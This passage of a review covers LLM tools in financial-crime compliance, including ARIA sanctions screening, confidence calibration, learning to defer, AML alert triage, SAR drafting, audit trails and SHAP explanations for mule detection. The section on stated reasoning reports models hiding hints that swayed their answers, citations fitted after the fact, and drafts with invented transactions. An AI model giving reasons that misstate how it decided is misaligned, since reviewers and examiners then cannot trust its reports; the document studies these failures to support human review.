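| GPT-4o without task-specific guidance | 0 | 70.5% | 65.4% | 46 | 4,046 |
| Fixed store of expert guidance | 1,000 in advance | 83.3% | 74.6% | 26 | 2,967 |
| Random queries | 1,000 | 85.9% | 76.7% | 22 | 2,727 |
| Queries below a confidence threshold | 1,000 | 87.2% | 78.5% | 20 | 2,510 |
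| ARIA | 50 | 80.1% | 71.5% | 31 | 3,330 |
| ARIA | 1,000 | 89.1% | 80.3% | 17 | 2,308 |
| ARIA, no budget limit | 3,121 | 94.3% | 88.1% | 9 | 1,386 |

Expert guidance helped. Without it, three methods in which models criticised their own or one another's output found at most 120 of the 156 matches. ARIA found 125 with 50 queries and 139 with 1,000. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, it found 131 with 1,000 queries. The same model found 109 when it was instead fine-tuned in advance on an equivalent amount of expert guidance.

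The benefit of choosing queries through self-questioning is less clear. With 1,000 queries, ARIA found only three more matches than the system that queried experts whenever a confidence score fell below a threshold. A difference of three in 156 could easily be due to chance. ARIA also made about 200 fewer false matches.

In ablations, He and colleagues removed one part of ARIA at a time. The results also suggest that what the experts wrote, and how ARIA stored it, mattered more than the method of choosing which cases to send them. With 100 queries, the full system found 130 matches. It found 127 without self-questioning, 125 without the step that resolves conflicts between rules, and 124 when experts could give only the correct label without an explanation. Ignoring the age of the rules left the number of matches unchanged but added about 100 false matches.

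Even the run without a budget limit had a precision of only about 10%, with 147 true matches out of about 1,530. That would be tolerable for a filter that passes its matches to investigators, but it is much worse when a match stops someone from opening an account.

The paper lists human experts at 100% on both measures, presumably because their decisions were used as the correct answers. The test therefore shows little about how well experts answer ARIA's queries. Average handling time rose from 0.13 minutes per case with 50 queries to 0.41 with 3,121. If those averages include the experts' time, each extra query took roughly one minute. An expert who spends a minute on a query, with the model's verdict and reasons already on the screen, may well miss things that a 12-minute review from scratch would catch.

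He and colleagues also state that TikTok Pay has deployed ARIA and that the service has over 150 million monthly active users, though not all of them have necessarily been screened by ARIA. They report no error rates from live use, so the evidence for ARIA's accuracy comes from the test alone.

### Errors made with high confidence

ARIA's main weakness is that a wrong verdict never reaches a person if the model labels it high-confidence. The run without a budget limit gives a rough error rate for these verdicts. In that run, ARIA could query an expert on every case with moderate or low confidence, so it decided the rest, at least 8,725 cases, with high confidence. In the worked examples, the expert's answer becomes the final verdict. If He and colleagues scored the test the same way and the experts were always right, all of the roughly 1,395 remaining errors came from high-confidence cases.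 About 16% of the high-confidence verdicts would then be wrong, or somewhat fewer if some queries concerned stored rules instead of new cases.

Most of these errors were false matches, which would have blocked innocent applicants. The nine misses would have let listed people open accounts, and a larger query budget would not have helped with any of them.

Another problem is that a limited query budget can run out early, because ARIA asks about uncertain cases in the order they arrive. If those cases were spread evenly, 1,000 queries would run out about a third of the way through the 11,846 cases, and ARIA would decide every later case alone, whatever its confidence.

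Expert corrections of moderate-confidence cases can improve ARIA's later verdicts, but nobody corrects its high-confidence errors, so it can't learn from them. If the store contains a clear but wrong rule, the model can apply it with high confidence indefinitely. Reviewing a sample of cleared cases, as the previous section discussed for sanctions alerts, is one way to find such errors.

### How well stated confidence tracks errors

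Whether ARIA's approach is safe depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The models gave an answer and a probability that it was right. The Brier score averages the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875.

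Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on questions about physical scenes and the wording of books. Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, which matters to a firm that wants a cheap model for a high volume of cases.

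The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so some of these differences reflect how many questions a model got right. The questions also weren't about screening. The results show that good calibration is possible but that a firm can't assume it, even with a recent model.

ARIA's self-questioning may make overconfidence more likely because it relies on a model assessing its own answers, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies as a basic source of poor calibration in models trained to follow instructions. Small models may be especially prone to overconfidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, a range that includes Qwen2.5-7B, state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

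Better signals may exist inside the models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found components in two models that inflate stated confidence, and improved calibration by adjusting them. Both approaches need access to a model's internal computations, which a firm has for an open-weight model it runs itself, but not for a model such as GPT-4o that it uses through a vendor's interface.

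### Learning to defer

Even with perfect calibration, a firm would know only how likely the model is to be wrong, not whether the reviewer is likely to do better. ARIA hands over a case whenever the model's confidence is low, an approach researchers call rejection learning. In learning to defer, the system also estimates each reviewer's chance of being right and gives the case to the person or model with the highest chance.

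Staff of Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, have adapted this idea to fraud review. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, based on anonymised real ones, with decisions by 50 simulated fraud analysts. Some were biased against older applicants, and some relied heavily on the fraud model's score. Each analyst could handle only a limited number of cases.

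FiFAR's results were discouraging for learning to defer. The fraud model alone had an error cost of 918, on a measure that weights missed frauds more heavily than false alarms. Rejection learning, which sent cases to analysts at random within their capacity limits, reduced this to between 746 and 768. Two methods that assigned cases by predicting each analyst's errors did slightly worse, at 765 to 790. Alves and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few frauds to predict which analysts would miss one. One of the two methods beat random assignment when all the analysts belonged to a group with simpler behaviour, such as those who relied on a few features of each application.

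The simulation also gives an idea of how much automation bias could increase the error cost. With rejection learning, the error cost was 731 to 742 for a pool of ordinary analysts and 813 to 816 for a pool of analysts who relied on the model's score.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method, DeCCaF, that did better. It trained one model to predict errors across a team of nine simulated analysts, using only one analyst's decision on each past case. An optimiser then assigned each batch of alerts as a whole, to avoid overloading the best analyst by sending her every case. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and beat the alternatives in five of six scenarios.

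In the sixth scenario, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. A missed fraud there cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, and the predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. Sanctions screening probably has even more lopsided costs and fewer true cases, so a bank may not have enough data to learn which of its reviewers miss matches. Both studies also used simulated analysts, whose errors followed a formula, and real analysts may be harder to predict.

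Later research has relaxed some of DeCCaF's assumptions. *PixSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of instant-payment fraud, cites FALCON, a system that models analyst fatigue. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates the abilities of people and models while they work, whereas most earlier methods learned from a fixed set of past decisions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds the option to pay for more information, such as a report on the device that made a payment, before anyone decides.

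*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that ARIA leaves open. In its setting, an LLM answers questions with different levels of confidence, and the system either accepts each answer or sends it to a queue of experts. No one checks the accepted answers. If a few early reviews make a confidence level look more reliable than it is, the system starts accepting every answer at that level and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

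Their solution is a pessimistic estimate of accuracy. Each confidence level starts with an assumed accuracy of zero, so the system favours review. The estimate rises as experts confirm more answers, and the system accepts answers once the expected cost of an error falls below the cost of a review. Under this method, ARIA's "high" answers would skip review only after experts had confirmed enough of them. However, the tests used mathematics and medical questions, and they assumed that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level stays the same.

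Accuracy in financial monitoring may well change as criminals adapt and lists grow. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that a firm automate decisions for a range of scores only while recent audits of randomly chosen cases support it, and that analysts keep handling cases without enough recent evidence.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how confident a system must be before it clears a case alone. Let *p* be the chance that the case is a true match, *C* the cost of a miss, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the reviewer's recall. Clearing the case without review has an expected cost of *p* × *C*. With a review, the firm pays *c* and still misses the match if the reviewer fails to catch it, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *C*. Review is cheaper when

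*p* × *r* × *C* > *c*.

As an invented example, suppose a miss costs $1,000,000, a review costs $25 and the reviewer catches 90% of true matches. The threshold for *p* is then 25 ÷ 900,000, or about 0.003%, which is one case in 36,000. If a model assigns a 99.9% probability that two people are different, the remaining 0.1% chance of a match is 36 times the threshold. To clear the case without review, the model would need to assign a probability of about 99.997% and be well calibrated at that level.

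ARIA's three labels are far too coarse for such a cut-off. In the run without a budget limit, ARIA cleared roughly 7,200 to 10,300 cases without an expert and missed nine matches among them, so *p* averaged about 0.1%. With the invented costs, reviewing one of these cases would cost $25 and prevent an expected loss of about $800 to $1,100. The rule would therefore send all of them to a person, unless the firm could identify a group with much lower risk, such as applicants whose dates of birth clearly conflict with the listed ones.

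The result depends heavily on *C*. At ARIA's average *p*, clearing cases without review would be cheaper only if a miss cost less than about $22,000 to $32,000. Bank of Scotland's £160,000 fine for one sanctioned customer was well above that, but most misses probably never lead to a fine. A firm would have to estimate the average cost over all misses, and it might also include harm to the public, which fines don't measure.

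Proving that *p* is below such a low threshold is also very hard. Even if reviewers recognised every match, a firm would have to check about 108,000 randomly chosen cases and find no matches to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the average chance was under one in 36,000. The 200 questions in ConfidenceBench, or the 11,846 cases in ARIA's test, are too few to support a cut-off of 99.997%.

The rule leaves out false escalations. If reviewers also stop some innocent customers, the cost of that harm has to be added to *c*, as does the cost of delaying other cases during a review. Saketos and colleagues include the cost of delay in their threshold. Staffing can also limit reviews well before the rule does, as the U.S. Bank case discussed later shows.

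The reviewer's recall may fall when true matches are rare. At the threshold, someone who reviews 50 cases a day would see one true match about every three years. If that reviewer missed half of the true matches, the threshold would rise to just 0.005%, so nearly as many cases would still qualify for review. If the reviewer always accepted the model's verdict, *r* would be zero and no review would be worth paying for.

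## Money-laundering alerts: reasons a reviewer can check

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a system that does the first sorting, or triage, of anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts and gives the reviewer reasons she can check. An LLM recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating to an investigator, and it must cite bank records to support its reasons. Software then checks the citations and tests whether the recommendation changes when the facts behind it change.

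### One alert from start to finish

In an invented example, a small importer called Harbour Tiles receives $60,000 from three customers in one week and sends $57,000 to a foreign company it has never paid before. A monitoring rule flags any account that passes on at least 80% of the money it receives within a week, and Harbour Tiles has passed on 95%.

The system first gathers a bundle of evidence. It filters the bank's records by customer, date, type of alert and access rights, then ranks the rest by relevance. Each kind of record has a quota, so a long list of transactions cannot crowd out the customer file. Each item has a fixed identifier:

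| Item | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Alert | 95% of incoming money left within a week, against a threshold of 80% |
| T1 | Transactions | $60,000 in from three customers, $57,000 out to a new recipient |
| C1 | Customer file | Tile importer with an expected turnover of $70,000 a month |
| P1 | Bank policy | Escalate rapid payments to new recipients unless documents show a business purpose |
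| H1 | Earlier case | Similar alert last year, cleared after the firm sent a supplier's invoice |

The LLM reads the bundle and fills in a form with its verdict, confidence, reasons and next steps. Every paragraph of the reasons must cite at least one item, and the model must list evidence that contradicts the verdict or is missing. Here it recommends escalation with moderate confidence, citing T1 and P1. It lists C1 and H1 as evidence against escalation, because importers pay foreign suppliers and this one had a good explanation last time. It also lists an invoice for the new payment as missing.

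A verifier, which is ordinary software, then checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts, dates and thresholds in the draft match them. If the draft gave the outgoing payment as $75,000, the verifier would reject it and send the model the figure that conflicts with T1. The model would then write a new version.

Finally, the system runs counterfactual checks, which change the case slightly and look for a matching change in the result. Some checks edit a fact, such as by adding an invoice for $57,000 to see whether the model now dismisses the alert. The system keeps the result only if a separate validator, such as a set of rules that approximates the bank's policy, also responds to the edit and the LLM's new reasons fit the new facts. Other checks remove a piece of evidence, such as P1. The model should then stop citing the policy and adjust its argument or verdict. If it makes the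 same argument as before, it probably never relied on P1.

The analyst receives the recommendation and the condition that would reverse it. She asks Harbour Tiles for an invoice, the document the system specified, and gets one dated ten days after the payment. She notices the date herself and escalates the alert.

### What the tests found

Torres and colleagues tested the system on synthetic data. Their main source was SynthAML, which contains more than 16 million transactions and 20,000 alerts generated by a statistical model of records at Spar Nord, a Danish bank. They also used AMLSim, a simulator that adds laundering patterns to invented transactions. Where the data had dates, they trained on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested on the latest 20%, as a bank would have to.

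They compared the full system with simple rules, two conventional machine-learning models and two reduced versions of the LLM system:

| Method | PR-AUC | Escalation precision | Escalation recall | Escalation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Decision trees on summary figures | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Graph model of linked accounts | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
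| LLM without retrieval | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| LLM with retrieval | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Full system with counterfactual checks | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the escalation threshold varies. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of alerts that are suspicious. Torres and colleagues do not state that share. Escalation F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for escalated alerts at one threshold.

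For every 100 suspicious alerts, the rules escalated 78, along with about 355 harmless ones. The full system escalated 75, along with about 67 harmless ones. It missed three more suspicious alerts than the rules did but created far less work for investigators.

Most of the LLM's improvement came from retrieval, which raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.59. The counterfactual checks added only 0.03, and without error bars, that gain could be due to chance. It is also unclear why the checks would improve accuracy at all, because in the procedure Torres and colleagues describe, they attach tested conditions to the verdict but do not revise it.

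The other results concern the explanations:

| Measure | What it counts | LLM without retrieval | LLM with retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | Citations that point to an item in the bundle | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | Sentences whose cited item contains the names and figures they mention | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Flip rate | Alerts for which the system finds a small edit that changes the validator's result | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
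| Counterfactual faithfulness | Cases in which the model responds as expected when a key item disappears | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Numerical inconsistency | Wrong amounts, thresholds or order of events | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Policy hallucination | Claims about policy that the policy documents do not contain | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Citation validity is the easiest of these to achieve, because it only requires looking up whether an identifier exists. A bank could refuse every output that still fails this check. Evidence support is stricter, but it is judged by matching names and numbers rather than meaning. If the model wrote that the $57,000 payment "had a clear business purpose" and cited T1, the sentence could count as supported just because T1 contains the amount.

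The flip rate measures changes in the validator's result, so a high rate does not show that the LLM's own verdict depends on the edited fact. The full system also uses the validator to search for such edits, which gives it a built-in advantage on this measure. Counterfactual faithfulness is more informative because the test runs the LLM again. In that test, the LLM failed to respond properly in about a quarter of cases.

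A model that changed its verdict after any edit, relevant or not, could also do well on the removal test. Torres and colleagues describe a test for this, which reorders equivalent transactions and makes other irrelevant changes. They report no results from that test or from one with conflicting evidence, and they do not name the LLMs they used.

The use of synthetic data also leaves open whether the results would hold at a real bank. Torres and colleagues wrote the policy documents themselves and generated the notes on past cases from transaction figures or the simulator's labels. A real bank has outdated customer files, contradictory policies and case notes that explain little. Real launderers also change their methods when a bank starts to catch them. No analyst took part in the study, so the results do not show whether people catch more of the model's mistakes when given these reasons.

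### Drafting the suspicious activity report

If the investigator decides to report Harbour Tiles, someone has to write the narrative. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives American SARs, that the final stages of preparing one take 25 to 315 minutes. Naik and colleagues first gave case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent for simple cases. In cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the models invented contacts and transactions even when instructed not to add anything, and correcting the drafts used up the time saved.

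Co-Investigator AI divides the task among specialised agents. A privacy layer masks sensitive details before any data go to an outside LLM and restores them in the draft. A crime-type agent ranks likely offences, such as elder exploitation or identity theft, and a planning agent selects specialist agents to examine, for example, the speed of payments, high-risk countries, customers' messages and unusual locations. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists. The writing agent combines the findings into a narrative with confidence scores.

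A validation agent then compares the draft's amounts, dates and identities with the source data, and its account of the risks with the specialists' findings. It sends discrepancies to the investigator, who edits the narrative and gives it final approval. The system stores the edits and uses them in later drafts. The comparison with source data can expose an invented payment. The comparison with the specialists' findings is weaker, because a narrative that repeats them will pass even if a specialist missed something.

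Six investigators from a fintech company rated the drafts. Naik and colleagues report that the system saves investigators around 61% of their time, but they did not measure time. The 61% is the investigators' average efficiency rating, 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, divided by 5. Calculated this way, even the lowest possible rating would count as a 20% time saving. The claim that drafts are 70% complete comes from a rating of 3.52, and the claim that the location agent has "perfect accuracy" comes from a rating of 5.

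The ratings suggest that experienced investigators found the drafts moderately useful. But Naik and colleagues do not say how many drafts the investigators read, compare the drafts with unaided work, or count the invented facts that remained. The missing count matters most because invented facts were the main fault of the simpler approach.

### What the audit trail must store

An examiner might open the Harbour Tiles file three years later and have to rely on its audit trail. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) say that an audit trail should reveal tampering and link technical events to the people who approved them. In their example, a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from a chatbot needs to know which model version, prompt and settings were live at the time and who authorised each change. These details are often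 scattered across configuration files and emails.

For Harbour Tiles, the trail would need at least the following:

| Part of the record | What the bank stores |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Copies of A1, T1, C1, P1 and H1 as they read that day, and the search that selected them |
| System | Versions of the LLM, prompt, search index, verifier and validator, with the model's settings |
| Output | The rejected draft with the $75,000 error, the verifier's message, the final form and any reasoning text |
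| Checks | Each edited fact or removed item, with the verdict and reasons that followed |
| Human actions | Who reviewed the alert and when, the request for an invoice, the invoice itself, and the analyst's decision and reasons |
| Approvals | Who approved this version for triage, and on what conditions |

A firm needs to keep copies of policies and customer files because they change, and the model's original output because running the model again may not reproduce it. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested financial tasks with random sampling off and found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were fully consistent between runs, while larger models were less consistent. The firm does not have to be able to reproduce the output exactly. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that it should keep enough to explain how a result came from its inputs and why the process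 accepted it.

The bank also has to link the files together. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records from LLM agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were ordered by stage and linked, an LLM acting as auditor found every item requested, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43.2% of the items when the same files were in no order, and 27.6% when it had only the final files. No decisions could be replayed in either case. The auditor had a limited number of lookups, so a patient human examiner might do better with disordered files.

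The law may require much less, especially when a bank clears an alert. American rules do not require a bank to document a decision not to file a SAR, according to regulators' answers published by NCUA (2025), the credit-union regulator. If a bank chooses to document the decision, a concise statement is usually enough, except in more complex cases, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will be stricter. Its *Article 77 Record retention* requires firms to keep the information they considered and the result, whether or not they file a report. An American bank that keeps only the minimum would have few records to work from when investigating an LLM that had wrongly cleared alerts.

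### Why recorded reasons are not proof

Even a complete audit trail shows only what the model received and what it wrote, and the written reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict. The mismatch was visible when Qwen cleared sanctions alerts despite its own findings, but it is harder to notice when the reasons fit the verdict. Feature attribution tries to avoid this problem by estimating how much each input contributed to an output, instead of relying on the model's own explanation.

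Citations have the same weakness. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines a faithful citation as one where the cited document helped cause the statement. A model can instead write an answer first and then look for a passage that fits. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by copying four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asking the question again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

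The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained further to find correct answers did no better. All of them had only 7 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for larger models. The test would still be useful in a bank, where the same amount can appear in a transaction list, an old case note and a customer's letter, and a citation to any of the three would pass the verifier.

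### Testing a model's stated reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether this text accurately reflects how a model reached its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

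*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. According to an LLM judge, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

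The higher figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 75% in the later one. Young suggests that its scores differed because the later study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and because the model may have been updated. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 83%.

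The model acknowledged the hint least often, 36% of the time, when the hint was a claim that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Similarly, a model might clear the new Harbour Tiles alert because the bank cleared the earlier case, H1, yet give reasons that mention only the new payments. Removing H1 from the bundle and running the model again would test for this.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer a user sees. A keyword search found the hint in about 88% of reasoning texts but only 29% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The search is crude because it counts any mention, but the gap is a good reason for a bank to store the reasoning text if the vendor provides it.

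Reading a model's reasoning does not make it easy to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered in solutions to mathematics problems by stopping a model after each step and having it finish the solution 50 times. They counted a step as important if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution, two steps looked alike because in both the model wondered whether it had made a mistake, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

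LLM judges that read only the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best score the measurements allowed. Training a judge for the task helped considerably with wrong solutions but much less with correct ones. The study examined small models and used no human judges, so an experienced analyst might do better on a financial case. Still, an examiner should not assume that the most convincing sentence in a log decided the outcome.

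### How far explanations help

Reasons can be useful without being a complete account. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, many of them short profiles of patients, employees or bank customers. The observers were five other LLMs. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

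(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 80% with it, they gain 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading: all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a preference for not intervening when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

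In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that people, too, were better at predicting GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 general-knowledge questions when they saw its explanations. GPT-4 is an old model, and the questions had little in common with financial alerts, but the result supports giving reviewers a model's reasons as a guide to what it might do.

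Reviewers can then test that guide with a counterfactual check. *Position* (2026) describes a general form of this check, in which the model should follow its stated rule on both the original and the altered case. A bank could run this check on a sample of alerts, including cleared ones, and store the results. Each test covers only the change the bank tried. If the model stops recommending escalation for Harbour Tiles once an invoice is added, the invoice affected the verdict, but the recipient's country may have too. To find out, the bank would have to change the country and run the model again.

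## Money mules: a complex detector explained after the fact

A money mule is someone whose bank account criminals use to pass on stolen money. Victims of a scam pay into the account, and the money soon leaves, often for another country. Some mules take part knowingly, while others believe they are doing a legitimate job. Mules are hard to spot because each part of their behaviour can look ordinary. Many honest customers also open a second account, receive money from strangers or send money abroad.

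In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for money mules at OCBC, the Singaporean bank where they work. The system has three stages: a statistical model gives each customer a risk score, an attribution method calculates how much each feature of the customer added to the score, and an LLM describes the largest contributions in a short text for an analyst. Unlike the LLM that Torres and colleagues used to triage alerts, this one does not affect which customers the system flags.

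### The detector

The statistical model is LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The model uses 280 features. Most describe payments over the last 7, 30, 90 or 180 days, such as the ratio of money coming in to money going out. Others include the customer's age, the number of accounts, and links to people named in earlier suspicious transaction reports.

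Zhang and colleagues started with 2,176 labelled records, 77% of them mules. The labels came from police seizure orders and analysts' past decisions. Because mules are rare among real customers, the researchers added unlabelled customers as presumed non-mules until there were five non-mules for every mule. Any undiscovered mule among them would have trained the model to classify a mule's behaviour as innocent.

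Zhang and colleagues trained the model on earlier data and tested it on four weeks in December 2025. At a threshold of 0.8, precision was 90.9% and recall 81.6%. The test covered only cases that analysts had reviewed, so the recall figure excludes mules in unreviewed cases. The features include the number of police orders against a customer. The paper does not explain how the order that produced a label was excluded from the features, and any overlap would have made the test too easy.

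### Shapley values

Nobody can follow hundreds of trees by reading them, so the second stage uses SHAP, a post-hoc method based on Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values are used to divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the average amount she adds when the players join in random order. SHAP treats the features as the players and the score as the winnings.

Suppose a simpler model used only two features: whether a customer receives money from many senders and whether the money leaves quickly. For a customer with both, the invented scores are:

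| What the model knows | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10 |
| Many senders | 20 |
| Fast outflow | 30 |
| Both features | 80 |

To leave out a feature, the method averages the model's score over the values that other customers have for that feature. Adding "many senders" first raises the score by 10 points, from 10 to 20. Adding it second, after fast outflow, raises the score by 50 points, from 30 to 80. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 30. Fast outflow adds 20 points when it comes first and 60 when it comes second, so its value is 40. The starting score plus the Shapley values always equals the model's score, which here is 10 + 30 + 40 = 80.

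Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, give the general formula. For feature *j* out of *n* features, the value is

*φ*(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *j*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features other than *j*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the score when the model is given only those features. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. With 280 features there are about 10<sup>84</sup> such sets, far too many to try. TreeSHAP, the version OCBC uses, calculates exact values much faster by using the structure of decision trees.

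OCBC's values are in log-odds instead of points. The paper's example value of +0.34 multiplies the odds that the customer is a mule by about 1.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 58%.

### What the attribution leaves out

In the two-feature example, the features are much more suspicious together than apart. Many senders alone add 10 points and fast outflow alone adds 20, so the other 40 come from the combination. The Shapley values split those 40 points equally between the two features, so the analyst cannot tell that the combination mattered.

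This can mislead her when she learns something new, such as that the customer moved the money quickly to pay a deposit on a flat. She might then disregard the outflow, subtract its 40 points and expect a score of 40, but the model's score without that feature is 20. Her estimate would be right for a model that always adds 30 points for many senders and 40 for fast outflow, and that model would produce exactly the same attribution for this customer. To tell the two models apart, she would have to change the feature and run the detector again.

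Correlated features cause another problem. Schwartz and colleagues note that SHAP may spread importance across a correlated pair, or give one feature a positive value and the other a negative one. OCBC measures the ratio of incoming to outgoing money over four overlapping periods. If the ratio contributed 0.8 in total but SHAP split this into four values of 0.2, each would rank below an unrelated feature worth 0.3, and the ratio could drop out of a list of the largest contributions even though it mattered more.

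SHAP may still be a reasonable choice for such data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested explanations by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from them. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, added up the curves and compared the result with the model's output on new data. SHAP did best of four methods on real data with dependent features. When they deliberately damaged some explanations, certain widely used quality measures gave the damaged versions better scores. A bank that relied on one of those measures could approve a bad explanation.

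### From attribution to narrative

OCBC's system gives the LLM only the ten largest feature contributions. Across the test customers, the 15 features with the largest average contributions accounted for about 46% of the total. The ten largest for a particular customer may account for more than that, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the figure.

The LLM also receives the risk score and typical values for comparison. It is instructed to cite only the ten features and not to speculate. However, it is also instructed to report suspicious patterns that explain the score, and the required format has fields for red flags, reasons and evidence but none for facts that lowered the score. A long history of regular salary payments could therefore be among the ten features and never reach the analyst. Torres and colleagues' system, by contrast, requires the LLM to list evidence against its own verdict.

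Zhang and colleagues compared three open-weight LLMs on 20 alerts about confirmed mules. Evaluators who did not know which model had written each text scored it from 1 to 5:

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Plausible mule pattern | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usable by analysts | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
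| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and the fastest but mentioned fewer red flags than Qwen. All three models sometimes explained the ratios of incoming to outgoing money incorrectly or exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. If a model reported +0.34 as +3.4, a feature that moves a probability from 50% to 58% would seem to move it to 97%. Ordinary software could catch that error by comparing the numbers in the narrative with the original SHAP values.

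The test used only twenty cases, and none involved an innocent customer flagged by mistake. A persuasive list of red flags could do the most harm in such cases, so the test provides little evidence about the main risk of the narratives.

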